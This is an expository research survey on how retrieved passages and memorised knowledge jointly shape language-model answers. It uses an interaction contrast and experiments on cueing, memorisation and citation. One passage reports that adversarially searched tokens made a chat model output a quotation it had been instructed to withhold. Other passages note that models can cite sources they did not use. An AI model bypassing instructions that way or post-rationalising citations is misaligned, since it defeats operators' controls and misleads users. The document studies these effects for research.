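# How retrieved context and memorised knowledge interact in language model answers

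## What it means for an answer to depend on context and memory together

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages that look relevant to the user's question, a program joins them to the question in a single prompt, and a language model generates its answer from the whole prompt. Developers use RAG because language models make up facts and because the facts they have memorised go out of date.

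Retrieval can be simple. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) ran a ready-made search system over Wikipedia and put only the top paragraph it found next to each question. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used more steps. They cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), fetched 30 chunks by word matching, had a second model reorder them and passed on the top five. The context is the text that reaches the prompt this way, and a passage is a unit of it, such as a sentence or a whole document, that an investigator can remove or keep.

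The model also has many facts from its training text stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Mallen and colleagues call this parametric knowledge, which means the same thing as "memorised knowledge". Researchers usually test it closed-book, by asking the model questions without any retrieved text. Tested this way on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that Mallen and colleagues built to include many obscure subjects, GPT-3 answered 35% correctly.

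A wrong closed-book answer does not prove that the fact is missing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model usually produces it when given the source text up to the answer, either alone or followed by the question. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models encoded 95–98%, but with step-by-step thinking switched off they could not recall 25–33%. The recall test was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about each fact correctly, including two that asked about it in reverse. For most purposes a looser term is enough, and an encoded fact can be called accessible if the model produces it when given only the question.

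A model can store a fact in its weights but need help to recall it, and text in the prompt can provide that help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Gemini-2.5-Flash, with its reasoning mode off, gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. When the prompt also listed the first nine kings, the model correctly answered Birendra. When the prompt instead contained meaningless filler of similar length, it named the seventh king. This is a single question, and the list came from the model's own earlier reasoning, not from a search system. But the list did not contain the answer, so the model must have recalled it from its weights, which it had failed to do without the list.

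### What led to an answer, and what supports it

Researchers have used "attribution" to mean two different ways of identifying an answer's source, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) separated in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds text that supports a statement, which is what a fact-checker needs. Contributive attribution finds the source that caused the model to produce the statement. People need this second kind to work out why a system gave a particular answer because, as Worledge and colleagues point out, checking a claim against an outside source does little to explain why the model made it.

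When Worledge and colleagues wrote about causes, they meant training documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to context in *ContextCite*, a method for scoring the passages in a prompt. They test for a cause by removing a passage, which is called ablation. If the passage led to the response, removing it should substantially change the probability of that response.

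Whether a passage supports an answer is separate from whether it caused the answer. When a model misreads a passage and states something false, the passage caused the statement without supporting it. With easy questions, a passage can support an answer it did not cause. Wallat and colleagues imagine a system that answers "Berlin" when someone asks for the capital of Germany and cites a document that gives Berlin as the capital. The document supports the answer, but the model may have answered from its weights and found the document afterwards, which they call post-rationalisation, and the reader cannot tell from the citation whether this happened.

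They also tried to provoke the behaviour in Command-R+, a model Cohere trained to give cited answers. They collected short phrases for which the model had cited a source, added those phrases to other documents and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was one the model had earlier judged relevant but not cited. Because the researchers planted the phrases and tested only one model, the experiment shows how loosely that model attached citations, not how often its answers came from memory. The 57% is also not the share of citations that are unfaithful, although people sometimes quote it that way.

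Removing passages gets closer to the cause, but it varies only the context, not the memorised knowledge. If the weights alone suffice for an answer, removing any passage changes little, and the investigator can reasonably suspect memory. In the Nepal case, removing the list changes the answer, so the test would show that the answer depends on the list. It would not show that the answer also depends on the stored fact, without which the list would have been useless.

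### The two-by-two table and the interaction contrast

An investigator has to vary both the context and the model's memory to see how each influences an answer. Let f be the probability that the model gives a particular answer, right or wrong, to a fixed question. The retrieved passage is either in the prompt or not, and the weights either encode the fact or do not, which gives four conditions.

| | Fact not encoded | Fact encoded |
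|---|---|---|
| Passage absent | f(neither) | f(knowledge only) |
| Passage present | f(context only) | f(both) |

If the model's token probabilities are available, f is the product of the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens. Otherwise, one can estimate f by sampling many answers and counting how often the answer appears. The right-hand column is easier to fill in because, if the model encodes the fact, it takes only two prompts, one with the passage and one without. The upper cell is the closed-book result, and a high value there means the fact is accessible. The left-hand column describes a model that lacks the fact but is otherwise identical. Such a model isn't readily available, and most of the practical difficulty is in finding a fair substitute.

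The arithmetic comes from epidemiology, where researchers have long asked whether two exposures do more harm together than their separate harms would add up to. Thompson and Zhao (2023), in *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction*, use the name interaction contrast for the quantity that answers this. In the present notation it is

interaction contrast = f(both) − f(context only) − f(knowledge only) + f(neither).

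The terms of the formula can be grouped into two differences. The difference f(both) − f(knowledge only) is the effect of the passage on a model that has the fact, and f(context only) − f(neither) is its effect on a model that lacks the fact. The contrast is the first difference minus the second, so it is zero exactly when the passage has the same effect whether or not the weights hold the fact. The contrast also equals the effect of the fact with the passage minus its effect without the passage.

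VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate it with lung cancer. In their data the risk was 0.0011 for people with neither exposure, 0.0067 with asbestos only, 0.0095 with smoking only and 0.0450 with both. The contrast is 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 + 0.0011 = 0.0299. Of the 45 cases per thousand among smokers exposed to asbestos, then, about 30 are in excess of what adding the separate effects would predict. (This holds for differences in probability; on a ratio scale the same data give an interaction of the opposite sign.)

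For language models, take the Nepalese kings again, with the list of nine as the passage and the identity of the tenth as the stored fact. These are invented numbers:

| | Fact not encoded | Fact encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Passage absent | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Passage present | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The contrast is 0.80 − 0.02 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.69. Alone, the list raises the probability by 0.01 and the fact raises it by 0.09. If the two effects simply added, the lower right cell would be 0.11 instead of 0.80, so the remaining 0.69 depends on having both.

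The share of the answer credited to the passage depends on whether the passage or the fact is added first. If the passage is added to the empty cell first, it gets 0.01 of the rise and the fact gets 0.78. If the fact is added first, it gets 0.09 and the passage gets 0.70. Both orders account for the full rise of 0.79, and there is no basis in the four numbers for choosing between them.

### Supply, cue, redundancy and suppression

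Four patterns in the table are worth knowing by sight. The figures in this group are again invented.

Supply is what most people imagine when they think of RAG: the passage contains the answer and the model takes it from there.

| Supply | Fact not encoded | Fact encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Passage absent | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Passage present | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The lower row is high in both columns. The stored fact adds 0.03 with the passage and 0.03 without it, so the contrast is zero. Much of the benefit of retrieval probably follows this pattern. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 a retrieved paragraph, its answers to 17% of the PopQA questions went from wrong to right, and for 88% of those questions the paragraph contained a correct answer. So on about 2% of all questions, retrieval helped even though the scoring did not detect a correct answer in the paragraph. In some of these cases the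 paragraph may have acted as a cue. In others the model may have guessed luckily, or the paragraph may have contained the answer in an unusual spelling.

A passage acts as a cue when it makes the model more likely to recall an answer that the passage does not contain. The invented table for the Nepalese kings shows this pattern, with a high value only in the lower-right cell and a large positive contrast.

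| Cue | Fact not encoded | Fact encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Passage absent | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Passage present | 0.02 | 0.80 |

An ordinary RAG evaluation observes only that one high cell, which is not enough to identify a cue. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that three models got at least 35% of the questions right on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that draw on several documents, in cases where the retrieved text was not enough to answer from. In some of these cases the text bridged a gap in the model's knowledge, which seems like a cue or something close to it. In others it only cleared up an ambiguous question. The 35% would also include any questions the model could have answered closed-book. The upper right cell is needed to distinguish a cue from plain recall, and the lower left to distinguish it from supply.

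Redundancy means that passage and weights each suffice.

| Redundancy | Fact not encoded | Fact encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Passage absent | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Passage present | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Here the contrast is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.85 + 0.01 = −0.79. Removing only the passage lowers the probability by 0.10, and removing only the fact lowers it by 0.05, but removing both lowers it from 0.95 to 0.01. An investigator who tried only one removal at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. The Berlin citation probably belongs here.

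In suppression, the passage makes the model less likely to state a fact it has memorised. We can measure this by comparing the probability of the memorised answer with and without the passage.

| Suppression | Fact not encoded | Fact encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Passage absent | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Passage present | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The contrast is 0.15 − 0.01 − 0.85 + 0.01 = −0.70. Mallen and colleagues found this fairly often, with GPT-3 answering 10% of the PopQA questions correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. The retrieved paragraph contained a correct answer for only 14% of those questions, compared with 42% over the whole set, so poor search results were a likely cause. GPT-3 is an old model, and the rate for current systems may well differ.

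Redundancy and suppression both give large negative contrasts, −0.79 and −0.70 in these examples, but the model almost certainly gives the answer with redundancy and probably does not with suppression. A contrast is therefore of little use without the four cells used to calculate it.

The difference matters most when the answer is false. If a passage supplied the error, correcting or deleting the passage removes it. If the passage was only a cue, it contains no error to correct. Deleting it makes the false answer less likely for this prompt, but the error stays in the weights, and another passage on the same subject may trigger it later. If the passage and the weights both contain the error, even deleting the passage achieves little. Cues also cause problems for citations. Because a cue helps cause the answer, a method that looks for causes will cite it, even though its text does not contain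 the claim. Wallat and colleagues list this as one possible citation outcome, and it fails their definition of a faithful citation, which requires the cited document to have influenced the statement and to support it.

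## Evidence that context can trigger memorised facts

The Nepalese example is one question put to one model. Even across many questions, cueing may not be the reason a model answers correctly after reading a passage that doesn't contain the answer. The model may have been able to answer without the passage, or it may have guessed. Extra text may help whatever its content, because the model does some computation at every token. The passage may also contain a hint that the investigator missed, or enough information to work out the answer without recalling it. An experiment is evidence of cueing only to the extent that it rules out these other explanations.

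### Facts that a model lists before it answers

The Nepalese example comes from a larger experiment that deals with most of them. Many recent models write working text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and in some models the user can switch this off. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning improved answers even to simple factual questions, which is odd because these questions need little reasoning. One of their two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified, labels questions by complexity, and they found no sign that the complex questions gained more than the simple ones. When they read the traces, they found few logical derivations. The model mostly listed candidate answers, described searches it couldn't run, and stated facts related to the question.

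To test whether the related facts helped, they had a language model extract the facts from each of Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces. They dropped any fact that only restated the question, and any that disclosed the answer by linking the question either to the correct answer or to the answer Gemini had been about to give. They then gave Gemini the remaining list as context, with its reasoning off, and instructed it to use the list if relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge.

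For comparison, they replaced the list with a sentence stating that the context held no factual information, repeated to match the list's length. They sampled many answers to each question and estimated how often at least one of k answers was correct, for k up to 100. On both question sets, the model did considerably better with the facts than with the filler. They plot this gain without tabulating it, but they say the short list recovered most of the gain from full reasoning.

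The filler was necessary because meaningless text also improves accuracy. In a separate test, Gekhman and colleagues left the reasoning mode on but replaced each trace with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose as follows, compared with no reasoning:

| Question set | Reasoning off | Filler of the trace's length |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.206 | 0.262 |
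| EntityQuestions | 0.457 | 0.554 |

Part of this rise might have come from the reasoning mode itself, which the model may be better trained to use. To check, they also ran the mode with a single "Let me think.", which did consistently worse than the long filler. When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off and was also wrong with the single phrase, but it gave the correct year, 2018, with the long filler. They attribute the benefit to the further computation that the extra tokens allow before the model answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and no length of filler matched a real trace.

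Tests of whether a passage cues memorised facts therefore need a baseline with filler of the same length as the passage. If the baseline is the question alone, a gain that may be due to the passage's length would be attributed to its content, and on EntityQuestions that gain was almost ten points. The filler in the fact-list test describes the context as useless, which might affect how the model answers. True facts about an unrelated subject would be a stricter control, because they would match the list in form as well as length.

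### Hints left in the list

A more serious worry is that the list still revealed the answer. The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question. A sentence about Birendra's schooling, for example, would have passed because it does not identify which king he was. The model would then only have to pick a name already in its context, which is much easier than producing it. In a different test by Calderon and colleagues, most models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the source text gave the fact, but the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones when the correct answer was one of four options.

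Gekhman and colleagues checked for this with a second filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer, even in a more general or more specific form. The gain shrank but stayed well above the gain from filler. This is the experiment's best evidence for a cue in the sense used here, because the context no longer contains the answer. The lost part of the gain is harder to interpret. Some of it probably came from the model picking out a name in the context, but the filter also removed useful facts that mentioned the answer.

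Even a list without the answer can rule out wrong ones. Listing nine kings of Nepal eliminates nine names, including the one that the model gave after the filler. The facts also came from traces in which the model was already working towards an answer, so its choice of facts may reflect an answer that it had partly retrieved. The list still does not supply the missing king's name, which has to come from the weights. But both points suggest that the lists were better cues than text chosen without knowledge of the answer would be.

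The size of the effect does not carry over to RAG, because the model wrote these cues itself from what it associated with the question, while a search system selects passages by how well they match the question. The experiment shows that text without the answer can help a model recall it, but does not measure how often retrieved passages do so.

### When the recalled facts are false

If true facts can help recall, false ones may misdirect it. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 traces per question. They labelled a trace clean if all its facts were true and hallucinated if at least one was false. They excluded traces that contained no facts or any fact the checker could not classify as true or false.

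| Final answers correct | Clean traces | Hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could produce this gap by themselves, since a model that has learned little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. So the researchers also compared clean and hallucinated traces within each question that had at least ten of each. They plotted the share of correct answers after hallucinated traces against the share after clean ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean no difference. These slopes are weaker evidence than they appear, because a share estimated from as few as ten traces is noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even if there is no real difference.

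Nobody deliberately inserted the false facts, either, so they may not have caused the false answers. An early mistake by the model could have led to both. A simulation suggests that the link is at least useful in practice. Keeping only the traces that stated facts, all of them true, would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Around half or more of each rise came from keeping traces that stated any facts, true or false, so the truth of the facts accounts for only part of it.

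This raises the possibility that a false statement in a retrieved passage could cause a RAG system to make a mistake about something else. Someone tracing the mistake would then search the retrieved text for the false answer and find nothing. Planting a false statement in a retrieved passage would test this directly.

### Whether the help is confined to encoded facts

A cue can only help a model recall facts already encoded in its weights. If cueing is real, text that doesn't contain the answer should help a lot with encoded facts and very little with others, which is the interaction in the two-by-two table. Calderon and colleagues sorted their questions by whether the fact was encoded, which Gekhman and colleagues did not do, and their test for encoding is itself close to a cueing experiment.

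The test gives the model the source text up to the answer, usually about 100 words from the opening of a Wikipedia article. One text describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. With reasoning off, the model tries eight times to continue the text and eight times to answer a direct question placed after it. It passes if more than half of its gradable answers on either task are correct. The answer never appears in the context, so the model must recall, infer or guess it.

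GPT-5 encoded 95.3% of the facts by this standard. When Calderon and colleagues asked it direct questions without the source text, it recalled 82.9% of the encoded facts. For the other 17% or so, the model could answer with the source text but not reliably without it. This 17% is a better guide to cueing than the 25–33% from the full recall test, which includes reverse questions that the encoding test does not.

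The 17% is still an upper estimate. The encoding test is more lenient than the recall test, since a model passes it by succeeding on either of two tasks but passes the recall test only by answering both phrasings of the question. There was also no control with filler text, so some of the difference may come from the extra length.

Guessing is a smaller problem. The researchers had rejected facts that a reader could easily guess from the text. Gemma3-1B, the smallest model they tested, encoded only 14% of the facts when given the same texts, so in most cases the text did not simply give the answer away. (A small model is also worse at inference, which makes this a rough check.)

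Context has the most room to trigger memorised facts when the subject is obscure. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. On the strict test with reverse questions, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts without thinking, but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Developers often add retrieval because models answer badly on obscure subjects. If these figures are typical, many of the passages they retrieve will concern facts that the model has encoded but can't recall without help, so a correct answer on such a subject is poor evidence that the passage supplied it.

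Calderon and colleagues tested the interaction by taking the facts that a model could not recall directly and counting how many it could recall with thinking switched on. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts in this set and less than 20% of the others. The following figures for three of the models are calculated from the shares of facts that the paper reports in each category.

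| Model | Encoded facts recovered | Non-encoded facts recovered | Approximate number of non-encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 58% | 16% | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 19% | 360 |

The researchers selected these facts because the model could not recall them without thinking. If the outcome is recall and thinking takes the place of the passage, two of the four cells are therefore zero, and the contrast for GPT-5 is 0.64 − 0.17 − 0 + 0 = 0.47. The figures for the two stronger models are based on few non-encoded facts, but those for GPT-5-mini are based on several hundred and show much the same pattern.

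Calderon and colleagues looked at consistency to test whether thinking also helps by making answers more varied, so that one of them is sometimes right by luck. More variety would raise the chance of at least one correct answer in eight, but it would not make the model correct nearly every time. In the models trained to think, thinking made both outcomes more likely, so variety does not explain the improvement. It is a fairly good explanation for the larger Gemma models, which had no such training and only followed an instruction to reason step by step. In those models, thinking raised the chance of at least one correct answer but made it less likely that the model was correct nearly every time.

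Inference is harder to exclude. The facts are simple and need no chain of reasoning, which favours recall. But a model that has not encoded a fact has probably also learned less about the subject, so it has less to reason from. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that inference would therefore also help more with encoded facts, and conclude only that recall is the simpler explanation.

The comparison is also limited as evidence about context because thinking provides both related facts and extra computation, and this study does not separate their effects. The encoded and non-encoded groups also contain different facts, and the non-encoded ones are presumably more obscure. A cleaner test would use the same fact and vary only whether it is stored in the weights. The next section describes several methods for doing this.

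### Text that brings out other text

Calderon and colleagues took the idea behind their encoding test from research on verbatim memorisation. In a common test from that research, due to Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, researchers give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the exact words. Their 2022 paper, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more passages when given longer beginnings. The model's weights are the same whatever the length, so whether a passage counts as memorised depends partly on how much of it the investigator supplies.

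A correct continuation doesn't always show memorisation, though. If the prompt can be of any length, it can contain the whole text along with a request to repeat it. The model then produces the text exactly, but the prompt has supplied it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a criterion that excludes this case by comparing lengths. For a model M and a text y, they define

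adversarial compression ratio = (number of tokens in y) / (number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes M output y exactly).

One test counts a passage as memorised if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt that produces it is above 1. If a 10-token prompt produces a 100-token passage, the ratio is 10, and most of the passage must have come from somewhere other than the prompt. Finding the shortest prompt is difficult, so a program searches for one by trial and adjustment at different lengths. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio can understate memorisation but not overstate it.

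Length is only a rough measure of information. A model can write out the numbers from 1 to 1,000 from a very short request by applying a rule, without having memorised that text. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside because they are mainly concerned with creative work. Ordinary prose is partly predictable too, and they mention a stricter threshold, under which the ratio would have to exceed what a standard compression program achieves on the same text.

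The most relevant comparison is with texts posted online after the models' training ended. These can't be in the weights, so they belong in the left-hand column of the two-by-two table. Their ratios were low, while many famous quotations had high ratios. A short prompt could therefore bring out a long text if the model had been trained on it, but generally not otherwise. A cue works in the same way, except that it brings out a fact rather than a verbatim text.

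The criterion also separates what a model has stored from what it will readily output. Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's chat model, not to give famous quotations. The model refused an ordinary request for one, but the search found a few tokens that, when added to the request, made it output a 16-word quotation verbatim. The instruction had suppressed the quotation without removing it. They report similar results for several methods that retrain a model to "forget" particular texts, since the ratios were not much smaller afterwards.

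This is strong evidence that a prompt can trigger memorised content without containing it, because the length limit makes the prompt too short to hold the text. But the prompts come from a search that optimises them for one output, and can be meaningless strings that no retrieval system would return. Memorising a sentence also differs from knowing a fact, since a model may learn a fact from many sentences without being able to repeat any of them.

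### Correct answers from insufficient passages

*Sufficient Context* tests a setting closer to ordinary RAG. It defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it, whether or not that answer is correct. A language model applied this definition to questions from three benchmarks. When the context was insufficient, the stronger models still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o, for example, answered 59.5% correctly on HotpotQA and 61.4% on Musique, another set of questions that draw on several documents.

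The researchers think that closed-book recall explains most of these answers. GPT-4o answered 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no retrieved text. That figure covers the whole sample, including questions with sufficient context, so one cannot subtract it from 59.5%, but it shows how much of the apparent effect could be ordinary recall. The researchers also report that many correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer closed-book. These remaining answers are the relevant evidence for cueing, but the researchers do not say how many there were.

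Even this remainder may include answers that the model could have given without help. A model can fail a closed-book test by abstaining, and retrieved text makes models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. If a model could have produced the answer but abstained, a passage that only made it more likely to respond would appear to have cued recall. The usual closed-book test does not distinguish abstention from failed recall. An investigator can separate the two by telling the model to give its best guess in every condition, or by measuring the probability of the answer directly.

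Guessing accounts for some of the rest. The benchmarks include yes/no questions, where a random guess is right half the time, and questions with only two candidate answers, such as which of two bands has more members. Other questions are ambiguous, and the model may happen to choose the interpretation that matches the benchmark's answer.

Mistakes in judging sufficiency probably matter less. The rating model correctly identified 93.5% of the sufficient contexts in a set of 115 human-labelled examples. It rated about 44% of the HotpotQA contexts sufficient. If it missed the same share of sufficient contexts there, roughly one in twenty of the contexts it rated insufficient were actually sufficient, far too few to explain a rate of 59.5%.

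On the 115 examples that people had labelled, however, correct answers from insufficient contexts were much rarer. Of the 52 questions with insufficient contexts, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 5 correctly, and GPT-4o answered 12. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard questions for this set, so the lower rates don't show that the larger figures are wrong, only that the rate depends heavily on the choice of questions.

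This comparison also had no equal-length filler, and the models worked through each question step by step before answering. Some of the improvement over closed-book answering may therefore come from extra computation, or from related facts the models recalled while reasoning.

Questions with more than one step most closely resemble cueing. One asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model that answers correctly takes the name from the text and must get the role from its weights. Without the text, the model might fail because it can't retrieve the actress's name from its weights, even though it would answer correctly if the question named her.

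In the kings of Nepal example, the question already identified the fact, and the list made it easier to recall. Here the passage supplies a missing step, the actress's name, which tells the model which fact to recall. When repairing failures, a developer could replace the film passage with any other text that names the actress, whereas a cue like the list may depend on details that are hard to predict. Both cases would give a large positive interaction contrast, because removing either the context or the stored fact would spoil the answer. An investigator can distinguish them by adding the actress's name to the question and asking it again closed-book. If the model then answers correctly, it could recall the role all along, and the passage was needed only for the name.

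## Testing for the interaction by varying both context and knowledge

The right-hand column of the two-by-two table needs only two prompts, and the only choice is what to put in place of the passage. Gekhman and colleagues found that filler of equal length can improve recall, but irrelevant text can also suppress it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded their memorised answer in over 60% of cases when context came before the question, whether or not it was relevant. Running both the bare question and the filler version is therefore safest.

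The left-hand column is harder, because every substitute for a matching model without the fact relies on an assumption that can fail.

### Comparing facts the model has with facts it lacks

The easiest method uses one model and varies the questions. The investigator sorts many facts into those the model has memorised and those it hasn't, measures the effect of a passage on the answers in each group, and subtracts one effect from the other. This assumes that the groups are otherwise alike, but the missing facts tend to concern obscure subjects, and the model may also interpret passages about those subjects less accurately. Matching the facts on popularity and type of question reduces this problem.

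Sorting the facts by a closed-book test causes a worse problem, because facts that the model can recall only with a cue fail the test along with facts that its weights do not hold at all. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), for example, counts a fact as parametric knowledge if the model gives it when asked the question without any context. This is a reasonable way to collect facts that a model has, but not facts that it lacks.

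This mistake can reverse the result. Take 100 imaginary facts and passages that act only as cues:

| Facts | Probability of the answer without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 encoded and accessible | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 encoded but needing a cue | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 40 not encoded | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the investigator knew which facts were encoded, the passages would raise the average by 0.23 for the 60 encoded facts (20 × 0.70 / 60) and would not change it for the other 40. The contrast would be +0.23, which correctly indicates cueing. A closed-book test instead labels the 40 facts the model answers correctly as "known" and the remaining 60 as "unknown". The passages then raise the average by 0.23 for the unknown facts only, so the contrast is −0.23. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the passages supply answers the model lacks, when they only cue answers it has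 already encoded.

*KScope* (2025) classifies a model's knowledge of a question as consistent, conflicting or absent, instead of just known or unknown. This shows when a model switches between answers, and in those cases the correct answer was usually among them. But even with this finer grading, a fact that the model produces only when given a cue would still look absent.

A better test for encoding uses a cue, such as the source text that Calderon and colleagues used. In all 13 models they tested, fewer than 0.5% of facts failed this test when the model could recall them directly. The test therefore rarely misses accessible facts, though it can miss facts that neither the cue nor direct recall brings out. The cue used to sort facts should also differ from the passage under study. If the investigator classes a fact as "not encoded" because that passage failed to bring it out, the passage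 will have no effect in that group by definition, which biases the contrast upwards.

Researchers can also check whether the fact appears in the training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) does this with nanochat, a family of models pre-trained entirely on one public collection of web pages. It separates questions by whether their answers occur in that collection, and compares the models' closed-book answers with their answers when given a passage. The passage is either about 200 words around the answer in the training data or, for questions from the reading test SQuAD, the test's original text. This is close to the full two-by-two table, but a model may see a fact in training without learning it, especially if the model is small and the fact appears only once. Because the passages contain the answer, the design tests supply and redundancy. Testing for cues would require passages with the answer removed.

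### Using facts from after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorised an event that happened after its training data ended, so *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, 2025) introduced a set of questions about recent facts. The method works with any model whose training cutoff is known, but it assumes that the developer stated the date correctly and did not add newer material later.

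A model can sometimes guess recent facts from older ones, so f(neither) may be well above zero. Recent facts also often concern new subjects. If a passage about a newly released phone fails to cue anything, the model may know nothing at all about the phone, rather than lacking only the fact being tested. It is better to use new facts about old subjects. For example, a prompt could list an institution's first nine presidents and ask for the tenth, who took office before the cutoff at some institutions and after it at others. The cues would then have the same form, and the model would know the earlier names in both groups.

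### Training models with and without the fact

A more direct method is to train some models on the fact and others without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used this approach to define the counterfactual memorisation of a document x:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x.

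Performance here is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models, each on a different random quarter of the documents. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given document and about 300 had not, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document. Averaging over so many models evens out the other differences between their training sets and chance differences between training runs.

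The same models could fill all four cells. If f replaces their measure of performance, and the investigator calculates mem(x) once with a passage in the prompt and once without it, then

interaction contrast = mem(x) with the passage − mem(x) without it.

The cost rules this out for large models. Those in the experiment had only about 112 million parameters, or individual weights.

The method also removes individual documents rather than facts. A recipe for Chinese pork soup scored 0.58, while a news item about stock options scored 0.04. The news item followed a template, and the models that had not seen it had seen many others almost identical to it. Similarly, if many documents state a fact, each of them gets a low score, even if every model has learned the fact. To remove the fact, the investigator would have to find and remove every document that states it, including paraphrases. A low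 score can also mean that even the models trained on the document failed to learn it, so the two averages are worth reporting separately.

*Hubble* (2025) provides eight matched models, covering every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens), and training data with or without inserted texts. For a fact in the inserted texts, two models that differ only in whether they saw those texts can fill both columns of the table without any new training. Because there is only one model of each kind, chance differences between training runs can still affect the comparison, and testing many inserted facts averages out only some of them.

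*Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares a model trained on unfiltered data with models trained on filtered data. The stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training, and the filtered models were trained slightly longer so that all models were trained on 550 billion tokens. But filtering on this scale removes background knowledge as well as particular facts. If a passage on the filtered subject helps only the unfiltered model, the filtered model may lack the background to interpret it.

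Adding a fact is easier than withholding one. The investigator invents facts and fine-tunes a copy of an existing model on them, that is, trains it further on a small amount of new text. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses biographies of fictional people, with randomly generated words as the names of their birthplaces, universities and companies. No model could have learned these facts before or could guess them, so f(neither) should be close to zero. The investigator can also train the facts into an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Tang studies adapters as a way to give a model retrieved documents without putting them in the prompt, but they would also suit this test because the same model can run with or without the adapter.

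Both approaches assume that the training adds the facts and changes nothing else. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that simple fine-tuning meant to teach models a new kind of reasoning often damaged their existing factual knowledge. The comparison model should therefore receive the same amount of training on different invented facts. Even then, a fact learned during brief fine-tuning may respond to cues differently from one learned gradually during pre-training.

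### Removing a fact from a trained model

Editing and unlearning both change the weights of a trained model. Editing usually replaces one answer with another, so the edited model has a competing fact rather than simply lacking the original one. If someone edits a model to give a different name for the tenth king of Nepal, a list of the first nine kings may cue the new name. "Birendra" could then be less probable than in a model that had never learned who the tenth king was.

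Unlearning is meant to stop the model from producing the fact, but it may only make the fact harder to elicit, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found with supposedly forgotten texts. That would be the worst failure for this experiment, because the model would fail a closed-book test but still respond to a cue, making f(context only) too high and the contrast too small. Before using such a model, an investigator should try to elicit the fact with several other cues.

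Researchers could also disable the parts of the model that recall facts, such as the "memory heads" discussed in a later section. This assumes that those parts do nothing else. Disabling a part that helps recall many facts does not isolate one of them, and may also impair the model's reading of the passage.

### An experiment that varies both

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, varied both the passages in the prompt and the facts stored in the models' weights. They collected documents about electronic products, mainly mobile phones, and divided them by date. They trained two models, ChatGLM3-6B and Qwen-7B, on 800 paragraphs of the older material, adding paraphrases and eight question-and-answer pairs for each paragraph. They kept 900 paragraphs from after 1 June 2023 to use as passages in the prompt.

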